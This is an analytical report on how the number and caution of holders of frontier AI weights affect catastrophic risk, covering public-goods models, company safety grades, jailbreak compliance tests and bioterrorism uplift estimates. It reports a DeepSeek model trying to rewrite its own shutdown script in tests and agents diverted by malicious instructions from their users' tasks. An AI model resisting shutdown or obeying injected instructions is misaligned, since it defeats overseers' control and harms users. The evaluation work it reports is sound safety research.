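The expected annual hazard rises by 0.345 percentage points with each additional holder, reaching 3.45 per cent for ten holders and 6.9 per cent for twenty. But hardly any group of ten has a combined hazard close to 3.45 per cent.

| Reckless holders among ten | Chance | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1.0% | 10% |
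| One | 32% | 5.9% | 45% |
| Two | 7% | 10.5% | 67% |
| Three or more | 1% | 15% or more | 80% or more |

Six in ten groups of holders contain no reckless holder and are fairly safe. In the rest, one or two holders account for most of the risk. The risk of catastrophe over ten years averages 26 per cent across all groups.

If nobody can tell what kind of holder the next company will be, the decision to give it the weights should allow for 0.345 points of extra yearly hazard, more than three times what a typical newcomer adds. This holds even if nothing went wrong after the sixth, seventh and eighth companies got them. In most groups the number of holders turns out to matter little, but that is clear only in hindsight and is no guide to admitting the next one.

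A clean record is also weak evidence that a holder is careful. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that a holder is reckless falls only from 5 per cent to about 3, because even a reckless holder has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. Checking holders in advance helps more. If an inspection caught four out of five reckless applicants and passed all the careful ones, the expected hazard of each holder admitted would fall from 0.345 to about 0.15 per cent.

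### Who gets the weights first

The straight line depends on every newcomer having the same chance of being reckless. If careful actors tend to get weights first, the line bends upwards. Suppose twenty actors eventually get the weights, and their chances of being reckless are 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 20 per cent. The table shows their cumulative expected yearly hazard for three orders of arrival.

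| Number of holders | Most careful first | Random order | Most reckless first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 7.4% | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

All three orders end at the same total risk. When the most careful holders come first, the second ten add more than twice as much risk as the first ten, so an estimate based on the early holders would be far too low for the later ones. When the most reckless come first, most of the risk is added early, and limiting the number of holders to ten prevents much less of it.

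Careful actors may get frontier weights before reckless ones, or the reverse. Training a frontier model takes money, engineers and chips, and firms that have these usually also have something to lose, such as investors and a licence to operate. Groups that depend on stolen or published weights get them later, and some of these groups have no such restraints. But a developer that skimps on testing saves time and may reach a dangerous capability before more careful rivals. The assumption that careful actors come first therefore probably fits the spread of weights from developers to everyone else better than it fits the order among developers.

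Publishing a model's weights lets the remaining actors in the sequence get them on the same day. If fifty groups with the necessary hardware download the model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for ten groups.

The order in which actors get the weights also affects how long a reckless holder has them. If the outlier in the group of ten gets them five years after the others, the ten-year risk is 29 per cent instead of 45. Each year of delay for that one holder reduces the hazard as much as keeping the weights from fifty careful holders for a year. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, likewise attributes the danger to many actors having both the ability and the incentive to deploy harmful AI over a long period, and suggests slower diffusion as one remedy. Delaying everyone helps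 mostly because it delays the few reckless actors whom nobody can identify in advance.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The same contrast between sums and extremes appears in the economics of public goods, such as clean air or flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the outcome. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people try for one prize that would benefit them all.

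Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's walls. Under total effort, the strength of one wall depends on the combined work of all the builders. Under weakest link, attackers can come over the wall's lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, each person chooses how much effort to make based on what a working system is worth to them and what the effort costs. Under both total effort and best shot, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. Under weakest link, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because any effort the others make beyond that person's level is wasted.

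Whether adding people improves reliability depends on how much they differ. Varian finds that if they are identical, voluntary effort produces the same reliability whatever their number, under both total effort and weakest link. If their costs of effort differ, a larger group is likely to contain both someone more willing and someone less willing than anyone in a smaller group, so reliability rises with numbers under total effort and falls under weakest link. Weakest-link reliability depends on the least willing member, as risk depends on the most reckless holder.

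Hirshleifer also found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more under best shot. Nobody can make up for a person who shirks under weakest link, but a best-shot contributor can hope that someone else will do better. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where participants moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules.

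Different AI dangers follow different rules. Theft of a model held by several companies is close to a pure weakest link. A thief needs only one copy and can target the company with the worst security, so better security at the others achieves little. Finding a remedy, such as a vaccine or a way to detect a hidden flaw in a model, is best shot, provided the finder shares it. If ten holders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 per cent. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, though, some of the ten would leave the search to the others. Fixing flaws in the world's software is closer to total effort, because each repair removes one vulnerability among many.

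### Whether AI safety is a weakest-link problem

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for applying the weakest-link rule to AI, which is that unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from wherever it first appears. The paper applies the rule only to basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI. It classes shared standards for safety assessment as aggregate effort, and breakthroughs such as methods for proving that software behaves correctly as best shot.

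The weakest-link rule sets the risk equal to the hazard of the worst holder. This is only an approximation, even for the part of the risk that looks most like a weakest link, the chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe. For nine careful holders and one reckless one, the rule gives 5 per cent a year, close to the true 5.9. For ten holders who each have a hazard of 1 per cent, it gives 1 per cent, when the true figure is 9.6. The rule therefore works when one holder is much more dangerous than the others and fails badly when holders are alike. Under a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of 0.5, it would on average leave out about a third of the combined hazard of ten holders.

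Following it would also lead careful holders to take too little care. In Varian's game, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so everyone does best to match that level. If the nine careful holders did this and let their own hazards rise to 5 per cent, the yearly risk would go from 5.9 per cent to 40 per cent. If only one of them did so, it would rise to 10.5 per cent. Care keeps most of its value when someone else is reckless, because any holder's mistakes can cause a catastrophe on their own.

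One holder's caution loses some value when another holder is reckless. In a group of ten careful holders, one that turns reckless raises the ten-year risk by 36 percentage points. If another holder is already reckless, the same lapse adds 22 points, because a catastrophe is fairly likely anyway. A company that spends heavily on safety can reasonably say that a reckless rival makes its spending less useful, but with these numbers the spending keeps about 60 per cent of its effect.

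The theory also assumes that everyone wants the system not to fail and that they differ only in how much trouble they will take, but some would-be holders want the harm. Varian treats attackers separately, in a model where an attacker and a defender each choose how hard to try. If effort is less of a burden to the defender, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it from trying again. If effort is less of a burden to the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort indefinitely. Appeals to shared interest won't change the behaviour of a holder who wants the harm, so the options are to keep the weights from it or to defend against it.

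Varian's results favour a minimum standard for holders who are merely careless. Under total effort, he finds that fining whoever can prevent failure most cheaply is enough. Under weakest link, making people pay for any failure does not generally produce enough care, and the law needs a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and charges only those who fall below it. It can also help if participants act in turn and see what earlier ones did. Varian's weakest-link game then ends at the highest level of effort that the least willing participant would accept, whereas simultaneous choices can leave everyone at a lower level. Early holders who publish their precautions may therefore raise the standard that later, less willing holders meet.

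A due-care standard works only on holders a court can identify and reach, which excludes many of those who download or steal weights. Other holders could help the least careful ones become safer, but Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which methods that make AI safer often make it more capable too. Holders could share monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms with a careless rival at little risk, because these are fairly easy to separate from capability. Research on making models reliable or aligned with human intentions is harder to separate, so sharing it might lower the chance of an accident while giving the rival a stronger model.

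## How much actual holders differ in caution

Suppose ten actors hold the weights and nine of them are equally hazardous. If the tenth is twice as hazardous as each of the others, it accounts for 18 per cent of the combined hazard, and governments should mainly limit the number of holders. If it is a hundred times as hazardous, it accounts for 92 per cent, and governments should mainly keep the weights from that holder. Nobody can measure hazard directly, so researchers have graded companies' safety work and written promises, and tested how readily the companies' models help with harmful requests.

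### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table also shows whether each company had a published safety policy in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

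| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered questionnaire | Published policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | No | No |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | D- | F | No | Yes |
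| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, so Mistral would be eight times as dangerous if hazard were inversely proportional to score, but only 2.4 times as dangerous if hazard were proportional to the distance from a perfect 4.3. The grades alone are no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

Openness also raises a company's score. The five companies that answered the questionnaire have the five highest scores, and answering it was one of the indicators. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company that worked carefully but kept quiet would score badly. The index does not account for how powerful each company's models are. Mistral comes last, but it is not among the eleven developers at or near the frontier, and a careless company with a weaker model may be less dangerous than a fairly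 careful one with the strongest.

The accidents of 2026 don't follow the ranking either. The four companies whose models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking tests were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the top four in the index. Companies that run many such tests have more chances of an accident, and those that search their records find more accidents, so a company with no known accidents may not have looked for them.

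### Promises on paper

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that governments and developers agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR found twelve published safety policies. Eleven include measures to protect weights from theft, eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and seven include a commitment to run tests that bring out a model's full abilities. xAI's policy has neither halting conditions nor a commitment to such tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assesses twelve policies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

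Both studies compare companies' written policies, and the institute's reviewers found in the previous edition of the index that practice persistently fell short of them. xAI's policy, for example, relies heavily on numerical thresholds, which the reviewers want other companies to adopt. But they found no procedure that ties crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds have little effect.

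A company's paper record can also change overnight. DeepSeek's failing grade in July partly reflected its lack of a published framework, and on 3 December it released one. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy sorts new models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

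- DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, once it passes a safety assessment.
- A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further risk analysis, protective measures and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model that reaches the level of the best closed models also needs written evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

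DeepSeek will test models without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without filters and 12 per cent with them.

The two lower tiers have a weakness because they depend on what other companies have already published. If a less careful rival releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that needed the committee's approval the day before no longer needs it, though it is just as dangerous. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It is still a real change for a company that had published no framework, but nobody can yet tell how DeepSeek will apply it when a release is commercially valuable.

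### How readily models comply with harmful requests

Government testers have found larger gaps. In 2025 CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, sent DeepSeek and American models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email, DeepSeek's was 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its user's task.

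A newer Chinese model did better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose but asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

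A twelvefold difference in compliance doesn't mean a twelvefold difference in hazard. CAISI tested the American models through online services with their classifiers running, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added protection. This is a fair comparison of what a member of the public can get from each model, but a poor one of what a holder of the weights can get, because someone who stole an American model's weights could also run it without the classifiers.

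Such a thief might gain more than someone who downloaded a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests in which the American models' outer safeguards were switched off to measure their full ability. The two most capable models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six and seven out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for Kimi K3.

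Compliance tests are also a poor guide to what a company does with its strongest model before release, when outsiders can't see it. CAISI also has a political role. The White House's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates. But the British institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests, and K3 helped with attacks in those tests too.

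### What would make a holder an outlier

Neither the grades nor the tests show that any developer is a hundred times as dangerous as its rivals. A gap that large could still arise if one holder had several bad features whose modest effects multiplied. In a hypothetical case where each of five features made a holder two and a half times as dangerous, a holder with all five would be about 98 times as dangerous as one with none.

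One such feature is using a model without testing it first. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies since 2021, and for only nine by the day of launch. Many of these models were probably too weak to need much testing. Companies may also test in private. Digitimes cites a report that DeepSeek quietly completed a study of frontier risks, and experts told Digitimes that Beijing's caution about AI leads Chinese firms to keep such work confidential.

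Holders also differ in their willingness to publish weights. Publishing adds the risk from everyone who downloads the weights to the risk from the developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release. They add that Meta had a safety framework when it published its most advanced models in 2025, but did not publish an assessment of the models against it.

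A holder's leaders may also go ahead at a risk of disaster that would stop other people. It is hard to tell the leading companies apart on this trait, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept building more powerful models.

A losing position can make a careful holder reckless. A company about to run out of money, or a government about to lose a war, has less to lose from a gamble than one that is doing well. A holder that outsiders can't inspect is even more dangerous, because no regulator, journalist or investor will notice its other risk factors in time.

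### Two outliers from the history of weapons

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. Soon after signing, it began secretly expanding its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

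The Soviet Union did most of the work forbidden by the Biological Weapons Convention, though more than a hundred states had joined. A few others broke the treaty, including South Africa, but on a much smaller scale. A ranking of states by their formal commitments in 1975 would have put the Soviet Union near the top, so its public promises gave no warning. The treaty had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that its staff believed the Americans were cheating too, so fear of a rival helped to keep the programme going.

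Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. It first tried to make biological weapons but failed, and the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Police had found traces of sarin production near its compounds before the subway attack, but the sect's legal status as a religious body made them reluctant to investigate, and they raided the compounds only after the attack.

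Aum's leader wanted mass death, unlike the leaders of almost every other organisation with as much money. Yet even with that intent, money, scientists and several years, the sect failed at the weapon that could have killed the most people. The danger of giving weights to such a group depends largely on whether AI would close that gap in skill.

Both cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often outliers occur. Many wealthy sects never tried to build weapons, and nobody counts them. The Soviet programme never caused a catastrophe on the scale that writers on AI risk fear, so even how dangerous it was is a matter of judgement. A police state could also hide a programme of that size far more easily than a company that sells a product to the public could. The two cases are therefore closer to a state's secret AI project, or a group that downloads weights, than to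 OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### The case that holders behave alike

Some people doubt that it matters much who the frontier developers are. They argue that any developer at the frontier faces the same rivals and temptations, and will cut the same corners. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a version of this argument in a newspaper interview reprinted on Magzter, saying that unregulated companies in a race to the bottom lack incentives to put safety first. If that is right, replacing one developer with a better-intentioned one would achieve little, and the number of developers would matter more.

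The index has evidence for this view. The four companies with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the area most closely related to catastrophic risk.

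Rankings also change quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Changes this large mean that a company's caution depends at least partly on circumstances.

Two events in November 2026 count against the view. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Neither company waited for an agreement with its rivals, although the institute had observed in July that no company would commit to moving first. The delays were short, and a company can more easily accept a short delay when it is ahead, so they are only modest evidence that some developers would hold back even if it put them at a serious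 disadvantage.

The argument from shared pressure applies only to organisations that can train a frontier model, which need investors, customers and thousands of employees, and not to someone who steals or downloads the weights. Among the leading developers, the evidence fits caution differing by a factor of a few, perhaps ten, better than by a factor of a hundred. Among everyone who might obtain published weights, caution almost certainly differs by a factor of a hundred or more, because a few of those people want to do harm and most don't.

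### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a count of each developer's near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test, relative to how much the developer runs its models. Large differences would show up quickly. If two equally active companies had one and ten incidents, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 85 times. If they had five and ten, chance would produce a split that uneven about 30 per cent of the time, and it would take dozens of incidents to establish that one company was twice as accident-prone as the other. The counts would be comparable only if the same outside inspectors searched every company's records, because otherwise companies that reported more honestly would look worse.

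Developers' decisions under similar pressure would be nearly as informative. When several developers discover the same dangerous ability in their models at about the same time, outsiders can compare who delays release, for how long, and what they give up by waiting. If one company released its model at once while the others held back for months, it would matter which companies held the weights. If all of them released within weeks of the first, the number of competitors would be the better guide to risk.

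It would also help to track how cautious a single company is as its competitive position changes. If a developer stayed careful after falling behind, its caution would be a lasting trait that governments could check for before letting it have the weights. If its caution disappeared when it lost its lead, governments would have to inspect it again each time its position changed.

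## Deliberate misuse and the number of people who could attempt it

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe with a frontier model doesn't need to hold its weights if they can use a copy that somebody else runs without safeguards. Researchers who estimate misuse risk therefore count people instead of companies. They multiply the number able to attempt an attack by the share who would try, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success would do. The best-developed estimates concern biological attacks, because a contagious disease could let one person kill millions.

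### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, estimates how often one person or a very small group would start an epidemic on purpose. He multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
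- the share of those who could also succeed outside a controlled setting, where suppliers and police might stop them
- the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- the number of deaths to expect from such an epidemic, which he puts at 2.5 million.

The first three give the number of able people, the first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and all six give the expected deaths per year. Righetti works through them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM fields, and everyone else with enough money.

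He then imagines an AI that helps science graduates plan an attack and raises the share of them who could make a virus from 1 to 11 per cent. He assumes it would also raise the share from 20 to 40 per cent among biologists and from 0.1 to 1 per cent among other people. The table multiplies his central values.

| Class | People | Able now | Able with AI | Would try each year, per million | Yearly chance of attack now | Yearly chance with AI |
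|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.60% | 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Total | 220 million | 124,000 | 1.13 million | | 0.8% | 5.7% |

Righetti gives an attack a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly epidemic risk in the table rises from about 0.16 per cent now to 1.1 per cent with AI. His published results are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, with 89,000 able people now and 981,000 with AI. They differ slightly from the table because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each quantity from a range. The table is based on 67 per cent of biologists and 26 per cent of the others succeeding outside a controlled setting. Righetti labels these figures as the share who would be caught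 or stopped, but his totals work only if they are success rates.

In Righetti's results, the number of people capable of an attack grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try. Biologists make up about a sixth of capable people today but account for three quarters of the expected attacks, and AI only doubles the number of capable biologists. Righetti also assumes that an easier task tempts more people, so he doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try. Without that doubling, the risk would rise only about fourfold.

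Righetti asked six experts and five forecasters with strong track records for their own estimates. The table gives middle estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Now | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able people, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly epidemic risk, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly epidemic risk, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
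| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Taken separately, the six experts expected the number of capable people to rise from 75,000 to 350,000 and the risk to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Like Righetti, they therefore expected risk to grow more slowly than that number. They had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

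The share who would try is the hardest quantity to estimate. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1. Public records also miss foiled or abandoned plots. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States set out to use the poison ricin, over thirty times the number on record. If ten times more people would try than estimated, the risk would be about ten times higher.

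The danger can also grow while the number of capable people stays the same. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year while the number of capable people stays at 981,000. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly distinguishes between risk from diffusion, which brings in more actors, and risk from amplification, which makes sophisticated actors more dangerous.

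### Trials of AI help for novices

Researchers can test whether AI gives novices as much help as Righetti's scenario assumes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, which is close to what a holder of the weights would have.

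Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected about 40 per cent to succeed with AI and 19 per cent without. At the much lower success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

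The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In Righetti's calculation, these results imply an increase in yearly epidemic risk well short of sevenfold. If AI made science graduates and others 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and did nothing for biologists, the risk would rise by about 10 per cent. At 2.62 times, the top of the range, it would rise by about 40 per cent. The comparison is rough because the trial supplied a working laboratory and did not test whether AI could help someone set one up.

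Novices with AI do much better at biology tasks on a computer than at laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work may be harder for them because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily learn from text.

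In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the transcripts of Hong's volunteers talking to the models and found another cause. The models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice on the same problems, so this part of the barrier has shrunk. Hong's estimate is probably too low for the 2026 models, but nobody knows by how much, because apparently nobody has yet published a repeat of the laboratory trial with them.

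Another obstacle is that few attackers would keep at it for long. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that, of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. An AI would greatly increase the number of successful attackers only if it helped people who would otherwise give up early.

### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

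Righetti leaves out states and organised groups, which have far more money and skill than a lone attacker. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, include everyone from amateur biologists to governments and ask who would be the most likely culprit. They model an attack as N steps, from intention to release, and an actor must pass every one. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power, meaning its resources and skill, along an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, steep in the middle and close to one for the strongest.

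If an actor with power x passes each of an attack's N steps with probability s(x), it completes the attack with probability s(x)^N. Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The expected number of successes at each level of power is the number of actors at that level multiplied by s(x)^N.

Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a step, ten thousand middling actors a 50 per cent chance and a hundred strong actors a 90 per cent chance. The table shows how many would succeed if all of them tried. The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

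| Steps | Weak actors | Middling actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 73 |
| 6 | 1 | 156 | 53 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 35 |

With ten steps, the hundred strong actors account for 78 per cent of the successes, although weak actors outnumber them ten thousand to one. With one step, the weak actors account for 95 per cent. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that the culprit in an attack would probably be a powerful actor, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. An AI effectively removes a step if it does the step for its user or makes it so easy that nearly everyone can complete it.

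Righetti's figures show a similar crossover, even though he considers only lone attackers. Biologists, the most capable of his three classes, account for about 74 per cent of expected attacks today and 21 per cent with AI. Part of his reasoning differs, because he also assumes that biologists are more likely to attempt an attack.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. For example, a person might have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of nine steps and a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a tenth. An AI that made the nine easier steps certain would make this person 2.6 times as likely to succeed overall, while one that raised the chance of completing the hardest step to 1 per cent would make them ten times as likely.

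Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that an engineered organism could cause a global catastrophe only if it were new to its victims and able to spread widely. Its designer can't calculate whether it will spread, he says, because that depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, which a laboratory reproduces poorly. He estimates that finding out is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps of making the organism. He concludes that only well-funded actors who intend harm could succeed, and that even a superintelligent AI could not make up for the missing data. He therefore recommends that governments focus more on detecting large secret programmes, which leave traces, than on limiting access to biotechnology.

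Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors pose most of the danger. They found that only for short chains, and their result about the hardest step supports his argument. His difficulty figures come from general reasoning, not measurement. He also discusses new organisms and global catastrophe, while Righetti considers known viruses and epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. If lone attackers had a 0.2 per cent chance of starting an epidemic instead of 20 per cent, 981,000 able people would produce a yearly risk of only about 0.01 per cent. The experts Righetti consulted disagreed strongly about that chance, so Montague could be right about the worst outcomes while Righetti is right about smaller ones.

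Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 model, think that AI companies have concentrated too much on lone attackers, leaving threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). Several states have used biological weapons in war. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no evidence that any state programme had tried to build one that could end humanity, but warned that the logic of deterrence could give an unstable state a reason to. The number of people with access matters far more if the danger comes from weak actors than if it comes from powerful ones like these, where the risk depends on which of them hold strong models.

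### The apocalyptic residual

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them too. The idea is that any large population contains some of them, whatever its laws and punishments. They become a serious danger only when a technology makes the means widely available.

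If a share r of people belong to the residual and M people are able to act, the chance that at least one person is in both groups is about 1 − e^(−rM). If r is one in a million, the chance is 9 per cent with 89,000 able people, 63 per cent with 981,000 and almost 100 per cent with ten million. If r is one in ten million, the chances for the same three numbers of people are 0.9, 9 and 63 per cent. A smaller residual therefore delays the danger but does not remove it, because enough growth in the number of able people offsets the smaller share.

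Righetti's figures give a rough size for the residual. He estimates that 0.03 science graduates per million would try to start an epidemic in a given year, or a little over one per million over a 45-year working life. People who want to end civilisation must be rarer than those willing to start an epidemic, so an estimate of one in a million for them is more likely too high than too low.

A forum post, *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, maintains that biological terrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was hard to use, and that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if it became easy. If so, past attempts are a poor guide to the number of willing people. Righetti lists reasons to think that few would want to. Most terrorists want attention more than maximum deaths, an epidemic would also kill people on their own side, and they tend to prefer simple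 methods that have worked before. These reasons apply less to doomsday sects and to people acting alone, who have few allies to protect. The historical record can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet had easy access to a biological weapon capable of causing a catastrophe.

### One holder can add millions of users

The number of holders affects Righetti's result by changing how many people can get dangerous help from a model, though it is not itself one of his six quantities. Suppose ten companies have a model as capable as the one in his scenario, and all ten keep the weights secure and block dangerous requests. The number of able people stays near 89,000. If one company publishes its weights, the number rises towards 981,000, despite the safeguards at the other nine.

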